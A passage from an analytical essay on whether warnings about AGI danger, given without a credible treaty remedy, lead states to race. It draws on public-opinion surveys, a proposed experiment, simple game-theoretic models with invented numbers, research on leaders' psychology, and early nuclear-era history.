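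The message also presented the race itself as the danger. Anyone who learns that an arms race could cause a war has a reason to oppose the race, whether or not a treaty is possible. A warning that AGI could escape its builder's control gives a similar reason. A warning that a rival could use AGI to dominate the world gives no such reason and might well increase support for racing.

The common-humanity message raises a further doubt because it described the same danger but had no clear effect. Perhaps people trusted Musk more than Hawking, or Hawking's hopeful words softened the warning. The result could also be partly luck. Three messages and two policies make six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test.

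*Paper Summary* describes a later study on the danger of AI itself. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory questioned 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they watched or read a news item about the risk of extinction, such as a CNN video of Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The share who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not rise.

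If fear of AI made people want their country to race, that share would probably have increased. However, the study had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in one sitting may repeat their first answer to appear consistent. Support for military involvement is also an imperfect measure of support for racing, since someone might want the army to guard AI laboratories, or want a civilian agency to speed up their work.

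### Polls on safety and leading China

Polls measure how much the public already wants to race, though the results depend heavily on whether the question mentions a downside. They cannot show the effect of a warning, because they do not vary the warning that people hear.

In spring 2025, RAND, an American research institute, asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent answered 6 or higher, including 37 per cent who answered 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public agrees with the White House that the United States must win. But the question attached no downside to leading, and a respondent could have given the same answer about leading in medicine or sport.

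A June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults asked a similar question with labels instead of numbers. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. A 6 out of 10 in RAND's survey could correspond to "somewhat important", so the difference between the surveys does not mean that enthusiasm fell. Leadership is extremely or very important to 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over but 26 per cent of those under 30, and to 54 per cent of Republicans but 34 per cent of Democrats.

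Americans' wish to lead in AI does not seem to come mainly from fear of the technology. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND concludes that many Americans want to seize the opportunities AI offers, and that worry about China reflects a wider rivalry.

Voters surveyed by the polling company Change Research wanted both AI safety and American leadership in AI, but mostly chose safety when they could not have both. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), written by an employee of the company, describes its survey of 2,702 registered voters. Forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, despite this trade-off. In the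 company's March 2025 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally, but a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down.

A poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, supports the same conclusion. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that copyright protection and restrictions on AI were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. The coalition includes actors, writers and musicians whose work AI threatens, so it has an interest in this result. Its poll is therefore weaker evidence than one by an organisation with no such interest.

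| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | A research institute, from its own income and donations | Nothing: importance of US leadership alone | 72% rated it 6 or more out of 10 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | A polling company | Stricter rules against global competitiveness | Majority for stricter rules |
| Human Artistry Campaign, published March 2026 | A coalition with an interest in restricting AI | Popularity of guardrails and of leading China | Guardrails more popular |
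| Change Research, April 2026 | A polling company | Stricter rules against possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | A research centre | Nothing: importance of US leadership alone | 43% extremely or very important |

Adopting stricter rules at home, even if China might take the lead, is a kind of unilateral restraint. In the 1980s most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze only if the Soviet Union froze too. Voters may see AI differently because domestic rules protect them from domestic companies whatever China does, while giving up missiles alone offered no such benefit. They may also have been thinking of chatbots and jobs. If the question had described AGI as a decisive weapon, a smaller majority might have supported stricter rules.

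Americans may also doubt that they would win a race. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 33 per cent were not sure. Believing that China is ahead could make a race seem more urgent or more hopeless, and none of these surveys shows which. The trade-off questions also do not mention an agreement that China would have to keep, so it is unclear how much that option would change people's answers.

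### Publics outside the United States

The claim is about rival states, so American opinion is not enough to test it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary independently and at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. One proposal might aim to protect people from AI harms through international rules developed by governments, and the other to strengthen innovation through national rules developed by technology firms. Each person made nine choices, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

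Safety mattered most to people across the seven countries, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the preference for governments over firms, or for international over national rules. People who considered AI riskier preferred safety more strongly. If innovation stands in for racing, this is the opposite of what the claim implies, since the most worried people should have been the keenest to move fast.

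Innovation is a poor proxy for racing, though, because the proposals never mentioned a rival. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured people's view of the risk rather than changing it. Cautious people may both see more danger in AI and prefer safety, in which case a warning would not necessarily make others prefer safety.

Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries most likely to race. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), although it was in the same direction as in the other countries. Yet Chinese support for regulating AI in general was among the highest of the seven countries.

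These results could mean that it would be harder to win support for a cooperative path in China and the United States than in Germany or Brazil. They do not show that the Chinese public wants to race. Respondents may choose national rules because they trust their own government to enforce them, and such rules could slow AI down. They may also take "international regulation" to mean a global body with authority over Chinese companies, rather than a bargain in which the United States accepts the same limits and inspectors check both sides. People in China may also be careful about what they tell a survey company.

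Respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Officials resemble this group more than the average respondent does, but research on leaders is a better guide to how officials respond to danger.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the danger of AI and the prospect of restraining a rival, then measures participants' views on racing. No published experiment seems to do so, although a recent or obscure one could exist. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Participants would read one of four articles, each combining high or low danger with an agreement that can or cannot be verified. A fifth group would read nothing, to test the further claim that a warning without a remedy is worse than silence.

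Every article should describe AGI as equally powerful and equally close. Otherwise, people who read about high danger might want to race because they had learned how useful AGI would be. Karnofsky feared this effect, but it has nothing to do with a missing remedy. The high-danger articles would describe an AGI that could escape anyone's control and kill people everywhere, whichever country built it. The low-danger articles would describe an AGI that engineers had found reliable ways to control. A later version of the experiment could add a danger that comes only from a rival's AGI.

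The articles about a workable agreement would describe how inspectors could monitor data centres, and would report that the rival was ready to sign. The other articles would report that experts knew of no way to detect secret development and that the rival had rejected talks. They would need to rule out an agreement explicitly, because some readers would imagine one if it were simply left out. A separate group could still read a warning that does not mention agreements, since many real warnings don't.

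Participants should answer the question about racing first, on a page that does not mention cooperation, which avoids the main flaw of the arms-race experiment. The question could be whether their government should speed up its development of AGI to have it before its rival. A second question could be whether it should do so even if this left less time for safety testing. Participants would then divide 100 points between speeding up, slowing down at home, negotiating, obstructing the rival and doing nothing. This would force them to choose between the options, whereas respondents in the arms-race experiment could agree with both racing and cooperation.

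The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of greater danger on support for racing, with no workable agreement | The same effect, with a workable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings without a remedy cause racing | Rises | Rises less, or falls |
| Danger makes people want to race regardless | Rises | Rises about as much |
| People who see no remedy deny the danger | Little change, but more denial | Little change or a fall, and more support for the agreement |
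| Danger turns people against racing | Falls | Falls |

The usual statistic for such a design is the interaction, the effect of danger without an agreement minus its effect with one. Suppose average support for racing is 4.0 on a seven-point scale when the danger is low, with or without an agreement. If high danger raises support to 4.6 without an agreement and lowers it to 3.8 with one, the interaction is (4.6 − 4.0) − (3.8 − 4.0) = 0.8, which would support the claim. If high danger instead lowers support to 3.8 without an agreement and to 3.0 with one, the interaction is still (3.8 − 4.0) − (3.0 − 4.0) = 0.8, but the claim would be false because the warning reduced support for racing even without a remedy. Researchers would therefore have to report the effect of danger without an agreement separately.

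Researchers would need about 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An effect of that size is plausible, because in the largest comparison, telling people that a remedy works increases the effect of frightening health messages by about 0.17 standard deviations. Adding the group that reads nothing would bring the total to about 3,900, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

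Other measures would help explain why people chose to race. The researchers should ask participants how likely an agreement is to work and how safe the country would be if it won the race. A participant who expects victory to bring safety is engaged in danger control, not fear control. The researchers should also measure perceived threat and fear separately. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) offers a ready-made measure of threat, and it deliberately leaves out fear, which it treats as a possible result of feeling threatened. To detect avoidance, the researchers should record how long participants spend on each article and include in the analysis those who skim it or give up.

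Both Americans and Chinese people should take part, with the other country as the rival. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) shows that such a sample is feasible, since it uses an Ipsos survey about military AI in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. A country with no leading AI company, such as South Africa, would also be worth including, because the effect should be weaker there if it depends on people believing that their country could win.

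## Theory and studies of leaders: when a warned government would race

A government could race to build AGI even if none of its members were afraid. Theories of international politics explain arms races as calculated choices by states that have nobody to protect them. Studies of leaders instead examine whether they react to danger as other people do.

### Self-help and the security dilemma

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that under self-help, where states can rely only on themselves, two states may refuse a bargain that would benefit both because each worries that the other will gain more. A treaty that slowed AI in both countries could fail for this reason if it helped the country that was behind to catch up.

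Self-help also creates the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as the fact that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid German trade and cut Germany off from its colonies, whatever Britain intended. An AI system that a state built to defend its networks would pose a similar problem if it could also break into a rival's. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) credits this argument with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

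Leaders who don't recognise the dilemma make it worse. They assume that the rival knows their weapons are defensive, so they take its objections as proof that it is planning an attack. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their views of how the First World War began, treated Hitler as if he had only limited and legitimate grievances. A government that sees its rival speeding up AI development therefore cannot safely assume either that the rival is afraid or that it is aggressive.

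### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether two states can restrain themselves depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so he leaves only if he expects someone else to leave or cannot risk getting nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

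In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two states in this position would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would most like to race alone. Assurance doesn't solve their problem, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint can get the outcome it most wants by racing. Jervis notes that if the game is repeated indefinitely, it comes to resemble the stag hunt, since cheating successfully once is worth less than continued cooperation. Repetition may not help with AGI if being first once gives a lasting advantage.

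Even states that would all prefer to cooperate may defect if they could not withstand being cheated. A starving hunter will probably take a rabbit for himself rather than help hunt a stag, even if he trusts his companions. Supporters and opponents of a crash American programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether the country could survive coming second. Opponents believed that America would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters argued, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

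Officials can also overlook cooperation entirely. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared three possibilities: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. As Jervis points out, it left out the possibility that neither country would build, which biased the analysis strongly towards a railway. Officials could reason this way even if they were not afraid.

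*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* objects that both games are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states. In the simplest form of each game, the players choose once, without seeing each other's choice, whereas governments watch each other for years and can change course. The games still help work out which beliefs would make a state race, but they are a poor basis for predicting when a particular state will.

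### Four beliefs about an agreement

A smoker needs to believe that quitting works and that he can quit. A state considering a treaty on AGI needs four beliefs:

1. The agreement would remove the danger.
2. We can keep our part of it.
3. The rival will keep its part.
4. We would see any cheating in time to respond.

A government might reject the first belief because the treaty limits the wrong kind of AI or leaves other countries free to continue. The second belief depends on domestic politics. Leaders need the support of their legislature, companies and voters, and they can misjudge how hard it will be to get. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with those of 13,687 ordinary Americans, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was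 more isolationist than it was. An official who made the same mistake about an AI treaty might never propose one that voters would have supported.

The rival's compliance is uncertain even when its leaders are sincere, because they cannot bind their successors. This makes the fourth belief especially important. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that how likely states are to cooperate depends partly on whether they can tell cooperation from defection. Inspection cannot prevent a rival from becoming aggressive later, as Jervis acknowledges, but it can relieve immediate worries and give early warning. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones. Two countries might first suspend their largest AI training runs for three months, check each other's compliance, and only then discuss a longer pause. If one cheated during those three months,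 the other would not have lost much.

A state that can detect cheating early needs to trust its rival less. But monitoring could also reveal how far the rival has got, which may be dangerous if the agreement breaks down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues, which showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make catastrophe more likely because competitors spend less on safety. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that neither side was training a forbidden system, but would not tell either side how close the other was to building one.

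### A model of the choice

An invented model, with made-up numbers, shows how these beliefs combine. A state and its rival each choose to restrain AI development or to race. Before accounting for catastrophe, the state's payoff is 0 if both restrain or both race, G if it races alone, and −L if only the rival races. Any racing may also cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of AGI, which reduces the state's payoff by C wherever it starts. The chance of catastrophe is a if only the state races, r if only the rival races, and b if both do. The state believes the rival will keep an agreement with probability q.

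| | Rival restrains (probability q) | Rival races (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0 | −L − rC |
| **State races** | G − aC | −bC |

If the rival restrains, the state does better by restraining too, as long as aC is greater than G. If the rival races, restraint costs the state L + (r − b)C compared with joining the race. Weighting each case by its probability, restraint is the better choice when

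q(aC − G) > (1 − q)(L + (r − b)C)

Suppose the state trusts its own engineers and thinks its rival's are careless, so it puts a at 0.1 and r at 0.4. If both race, either could finish first and both would be in a hurry, so it puts b at 0.3. G and L are both 10. A scientist then persuades the government that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as it had thought, so C rises from 100 to 1,000.

If the government thinks its rival has only a 40 per cent chance of complying, the warning raises the advantage of racing from 12 to 30. Before the warning, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 × (10 − 10) = 0 and the right side is 0.6 × (10 + 10) = 12. After the warning, the left side is 0.4 × (100 − 10) = 36 and the right side is 0.6 × (10 + 100) = 66. The table compares this government with one that trusts its rival more and one that thinks both countries' engineers are equally dangerous.

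| What the state believes | q | Better choice before the warning (C = 100) | Better choice after it (C = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is careless (a = 0.1, r = 0.4, b = 0.3) | 0.4 | Racing, by 12 | Racing, by 30 |
| Rival is careless (a = 0.1, r = 0.4, b = 0.3) | 0.7 | Racing, by 6 | Restraint, by 30 |
| Both are equally dangerous (a = r = 0.2, b = 0.3) | 0.4 | Restraint, by 4 | Restraint, by 130 |

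Each extra unit of C adds qa to the case for restraint and (1 − q)(r − b) to the case for racing. A more alarming warning therefore strengthens the case for racing only if the state thinks the rival racing alone is more dangerous than both countries racing, and has little trust in an agreement. With a careless rival and the numbers above, little trust means q below 0.5. If the state thinks a race is at least as dangerous as letting the rival race alone, a more alarming warning always strengthens the case for restraint.

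In the first two rows, the model's results match what the fear-appeal version of the claim predicts, even though the model does not include fear. A warning makes a distrustful state more inclined to race, and a treaty credible enough to raise q from 0.4 to 0.7 would reverse its decision. Finding this pattern in people's answers to an experiment would therefore not, alone, show whether they were defending themselves against fear or making a calculation.

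A government's belief that its own entry makes a race safer is questionable, because joining could encourage its rival to hurry. The belief might be reasonable for a country with a large lead and much better safety engineers, but both governments could easily believe this of themselves. They could both be right only if a race between them were safer than either country developing AI alone, which is hard to believe.

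In the model, a warning that AGI is dangerous also has a different effect from news that it is powerful. News of its power increases G and L. Raising both by 10 makes restraint 10 points less attractive, however much the state trusts its rival. The third government in the table preferred restraint by 4 points before the warning, and this news alone would make it prefer racing by 6. This is the kind of case Karnofsky worries about, in which officials hear about the power and miss the danger.

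Inspection can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose that inspectors would catch the careless rival early enough for the state to start racing again with a total loss of 5, which replaces L + (r − b)C in the inequality. With q at 0.4 and C at 1,000, the state would now prefer restraint by 33, whereas without inspectors it preferred racing by 30. If C were still 100, it would prefer racing by 3 even with inspectors. In this example, inspection changes a government's decision only if it has taken the warning seriously.

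To prevent a race, a treaty must also keep the risk of catastrophe low when everyone obeys it. Suppose the government with a q of 0.7 learns that the agreement would leave a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even if both sides complied. At a C of 1,000, this reduces the value of restraint by 0.7 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 35. Restraint's previous advantage was only 30, so racing becomes the better choice again.

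### Published models of an AI race

Roussel and colleagues modelled a choice between racing to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work, and pausing its development. One state is ahead and the other is behind. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, identifies four situations:

- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's success more than a catastrophe.
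- **Trust:** both prefer a mutual pause, but each would race if it expected the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, while the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause.

In this model, a pause becomes the better choice as states come to see losing control as worse, so a warning about the danger discourages racing, contrary to the claim. But both states have the same 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when they race, so neither can believe that AI is safer in its own hands. The invented model gives a similar result when both countries are equally dangerous. With a and r at 0.2 and b at 0.3, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 50 and an assurance game if C is between 50 and 100. If C is above 100, each state should hold back whatever the other does.

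With a careless rival, the state never reaches that last stage. It is in a prisoner's dilemma while C is below 100 and in an assurance game at any higher value. The warning still reduces how much the state needs to trust its rival. When C is 1,000, the state should restrain itself if it thinks the rival is more than 55 per cent likely to comply, but even the most extreme warning would not lower that threshold below 50 per cent. The models disagree because they differ on whether governments think a rival's AI is more dangerous than their own.

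Two other results from Roussel and colleagues complicate the advice to warn. States are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence can be built, and less inclined when they are moderately unsure. A scientist who says that superintelligence is both certain and deadly may therefore encourage racing with the claim of certainty while discouraging it with the claim of danger. The warning may also persuade only the leading state, which produces what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. That state would then pause and lose its lead without preventing a race.

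In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states rationally protect their own survival. If so, they argue, a rival has good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a great power could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, whoever ran the system would have enough power at home to threaten democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma (an assurance game), in which each would race only if it expected others to.

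That conclusion is less secure than the dangers they list. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and the choice depends on that likelihood as well as on how bad the result would be. A leader who thinks a loss of control is almost impossible in his own country still has an incentive to race alone. The danger of a rival's attack may influence him more, since he can worry about it without doubting his engineers. In the invented model, that danger would increase *a*, the chance of catastrophe when the state races alone.

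Their argument also suggests what a state that cannot win might do. The model includes only racing and restraint, but a country with few advanced chips but a capable army or intelligence service could try to sabotage the leader's project. If it had nuclear weapons, it might risk a limited attack in the hope that fear of escalation would prevent full retaliation. Either move would be a form of self-help other than racing, and a frightening warning could encourage it.

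Leaders may also take risks that outsiders would consider unacceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. The distrustful government in the first row of the table accepts at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe because it expects restraint to turn out worse.

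### How leaders respond to fear

Calculations like these take a leader's beliefs as given, but fear might change them. In *Decision Making* (1977), Leon Mann and Irving Janis, who had run the early experiment on dental hygiene, described how people cope when every option carries serious risks. If they hope to find a better option and think they have time to look, they search carefully. If they have hope but too little time, they panic and seize on whatever promises quick relief. If they see no hope of anything better, they resort to what Janis and Mann called defensive avoidance. They put off the decision, pass it to someone else, or engage in "bolstering", choosing the least objectionable option and exaggerating its merits.

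Hopelessness plays much the same role here as low efficacy does in Witte's theory, but bolstering can lead to action. A president might believe that his own country's AGI had a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. He sees no treaty that the rival would keep and cannot bear to let the rival build AGI first, so he decides to race. To live with the decision, he persuades himself that the chance is only 10 per cent. His fear has then produced a belief that makes racing look sensible. This is the most plausible psychological route from a missing remedy to a race, and it makes racing part of a defensive response. But the same president could also delay or appoint a committee, and the theory does not predict which he would choose.

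In the 1980s Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used similar ideas to explain why threats sometimes fail to deter. They argued that leaders under strong political or strategic pressure, who see no acceptable alternative to a confrontation, can convince themselves it will succeed. One of Lebow's cases was the Argentine junta, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 expecting Britain not to fight for them. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in 1989 that such research concentrates on cases in which deterrence failed. Because it leaves out leaders who backed down under the same pressure, it shows that wishful thinking can happen but not how often desperate leaders engage in it.

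Fear and anger can also have opposite effects. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 Americans, making some more afraid of terrorism and others angrier about it. Fear increased people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both. Fear also increased support for conciliatory policies, and anger increased support for punitive ones. If officials react similarly, a warning that AGI could escape anyone's control would make them cautious, while a warning that a hostile country is about to use AGI against them might make them angry, optimistic and readier to race. The Oxford experiment in which a warning of catastrophic war reduced Americans' support for military AI fits this distinction, although it measured neither emotion.

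By contrast, Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, treats fear and anger as joint causes of violence. He writes that fear makes an animal violent only when it cannot flee, and that a national leader may feel similarly cornered if he would lose power at home by giving in to an enemy. This would help explain why frightened people are sometimes conciliatory and sometimes aggressive. It would also support the claim that warnings without a credible remedy lead states to race, because a credible treaty gives a frightened leader a way out. But Frank, a psychiatrist, was extending observations about animals to heads of government and did not test the comparison.

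He also thought that appeals to fear were counterproductive with security officials. He argued that people reach high office partly because they can endure fear, so they dismiss anyone who tries to scare them as a coward. If he was right, adding a treaty to the warning would not make them listen. Frank describes successful leaders as optimistic about their ability to prevail and quick to suspect others, which suggests a different reason to expect a race. An optimist underestimates the danger of his own country's AI, and a suspicious person underestimates the chance that a rival will comply. In the invented model, these errors lower a and q, and each change makes racing look better.

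### Comparing leaders with the public

Researchers can rarely experiment on heads of government, so they often study lower-ranking officials or the public instead. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer tested whether this is reasonable by collecting studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups' responses differed significantly for only 19 of 162 experimental treatments, or 12 per cent, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

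When Guntermann and Lenz removed treatments that were not political or not real treatments, and combined similar ones, the share rose to 23 per cent. More seriously, they found that few treatments had much effect. Only 28 significantly changed the public's answers, and only 30 changed the elites'. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike even if they would react very differently to something that mattered to them. The public responded significantly differently from elites to 19 of the 30 treatments that affected elites.

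The figure of 19 out of 30 probably exaggerates the difference. Some of the treatments chosen for their clear effects on elites had large effects by chance, so the public's response to them will tend to look smaller. The results therefore do not show that leaders respond to danger differently from the public. But the case for assuming that a cabinet will react like a sample of voters is weaker than the original 12 per cent suggests.

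Leaders' opinions are easier to compare with the public's than their reactions are. In groups that received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public. Kertzer's comparison of foreign policy attitudes gave correlations between 0.38 and 0.80, which rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from who gets into office rather than from holding it. This makes surveys of educated, well-paid people a somewhat better guide to officials' views on AI than surveys of everyone, but an official filling in a questionnaire faces none of the pressure of a real decision.

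### Whether a state can behave like a frightened person

Even if ministers react to fear as other people do, their government may not, because the defence minister may be frightened while the finance minister is calm. Frank writes that new weapons quickly gain scientific, commercial, bureaucratic and military supporters, and that once a unit has its budget, the work proceeds almost automatically from research to deployment. An AI programme with that kind of support could speed up without anyone in it being afraid, and it might continue after its leaders had calmed down. Frank also considers leaders among the most emotionally stable members of their societies, because they have survived many stressful situations on their way to power.

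Supporters of the psychological view can reply that a few people sometimes make the decision that matters, quickly and under great strain. Frank himself accepts that emotions have influenced leaders in crises, and he adds that the only real decision about a weapon is often the first. If so, the state of mind of those who make it could affect policy for decades. Officials have time to study and argue about a warning that arrives over several years. They would have much less time after sudden news that a rival is months away from AGI, and the model of a frightened person would fit them better.

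Leaders also calculate from beliefs that emotion can alter. Jervis stresses that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. After the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for security, so it kept a larger army and reacted faster to German assertiveness. Two governments could likewise read the same report on AGI, reach very different estimates of the danger and of their rival's honesty, and reason correctly from those estimates to opposite policies.

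A historian with access to a government's papers could sometimes tell calculation from bolstering by the order of events. Officials who were calculating should have judged the danger from their own programme to be low before they decided to race, while officials who were bolstering should have become more confident in the programme's safety after that decision, without new technical evidence.

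## Historical cases: what states did when warned of a common danger

Scientists have warned governments of a common danger before, and historians can now read much of what those governments thought about it. Four cases bear on the claim: the 1939 letter about a German atomic bomb, the atomic scientists' campaign after Hiroshima, the ozone treaty of 1987, and the warning of nuclear winter in 1983. For each case, the questions are what danger the scientists described and whether they named a rival, what remedy they offered and whether a government could believe in it, and what governments then did and what besides the warning could explain it.

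### The Einstein-Szilard letter

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, was afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August, said that a chain reaction in uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible, and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and physicists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. Szilard and Einstein asked for a national remedy: an official to keep in touch with the physicists, money for experiments and a secure supply of ore.

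Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, but its first grant was only $6,000. Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control nuclear technology. The American project began in October 1941. By then a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and could affect the war, which the United States was now closer to joining. Roosevelt had known for two years that Germany might build a bomb, so the warning alone does not explain when he acted.

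Fear of Germany did help motivate the American atomic bomb programme, but the programme outlasted that fear. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, later wrote in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Americans had worked "under the stimulus of the fear that the Germans might be at it". The German programme never got far, and the American one continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

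Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is a poor test of whether the lack of a treaty leads states to race. They asked for a national programme, which was eventually set up. Nobody offered Roosevelt an agreement with Hitler, who invaded Poland a month after the letter was dated. The danger was also a bomb in German hands, not a bomb that might destroy whoever built it. A warning that China could reach AGI first is much more like this letter than a warning that AGI could escape anyone's control.

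### The atomic scientists' campaign

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr became the first prominent scientist to propose a joint remedy, but he made little headway. He urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and Roosevelt came to suspect that he might be a security risk. Churchill was worried about a wartime secret, so his hostility does not show that he was trying to escape a fear of the bomb, although attacking the messenger is a typical defensive response.

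After Hiroshima, the War Department asked the scientists who had built the bomb to say as little as possible. They broke their silence in October 1945, when the department released a bill they thought would put atomic research under military control (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). By the end of the month they had founded a national federation.

In February 1946 William Higinbotham, the federation's chairman, summed up its message in a letter asking the War Advertising Council for help. According to Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, he wrote that there was no defence against atomic weapons, that the United States could not keep the knowledge of how to build them secret for long, and that some form of international control was therefore necessary.

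The first two points, that there was no defence and no secret, ruled out two ways Americans might have hoped to protect themselves alone, but they could still build so many bombs that nobody would dare to attack them. The chemist Harold Urey considered that option in *Science* and rejected it in favour of a world government with inspectors and enough force to stop anyone from making bombs. Many readers must have found a larger arsenal easier to imagine than such a government.

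The scientists deliberately frightened people. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998), a collection of essays on American responses to nuclear weapons, quotes the first line of Urey's article in *Collier's* magazine: "I write this to frighten you." An office manager for the Chicago scientists advised one speaker to "Scare them a little". According to Boyer, these speeches and articles always ended by calling for international control. The campaign therefore offered a remedy, but one that depended on governments that did not trust each other.

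Ordinary people could do little about the atomic danger. Radio announcements, which began in late summer 1946, told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups, and the scientists could not afford a pamphlet that would have explained more. Melillo argues that the campaign missed an opportunity by not giving people something to do, and that this helped make the arms race possible. The timing counts against this argument, because according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up whatever hope it had for international control by the middle of 1946, before the announcements began.

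### The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans

In March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the most detailed American plan for international control, which Oppenheimer had largely drafted. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb, because the planners thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

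The plan had technical and political gaps. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope that would make it useless for bombs, but other scientists soon pointed out that this was impractical. The plan did not specify whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or give them to the United Nations. It also let the country continue its atomic work until the authority was ready.

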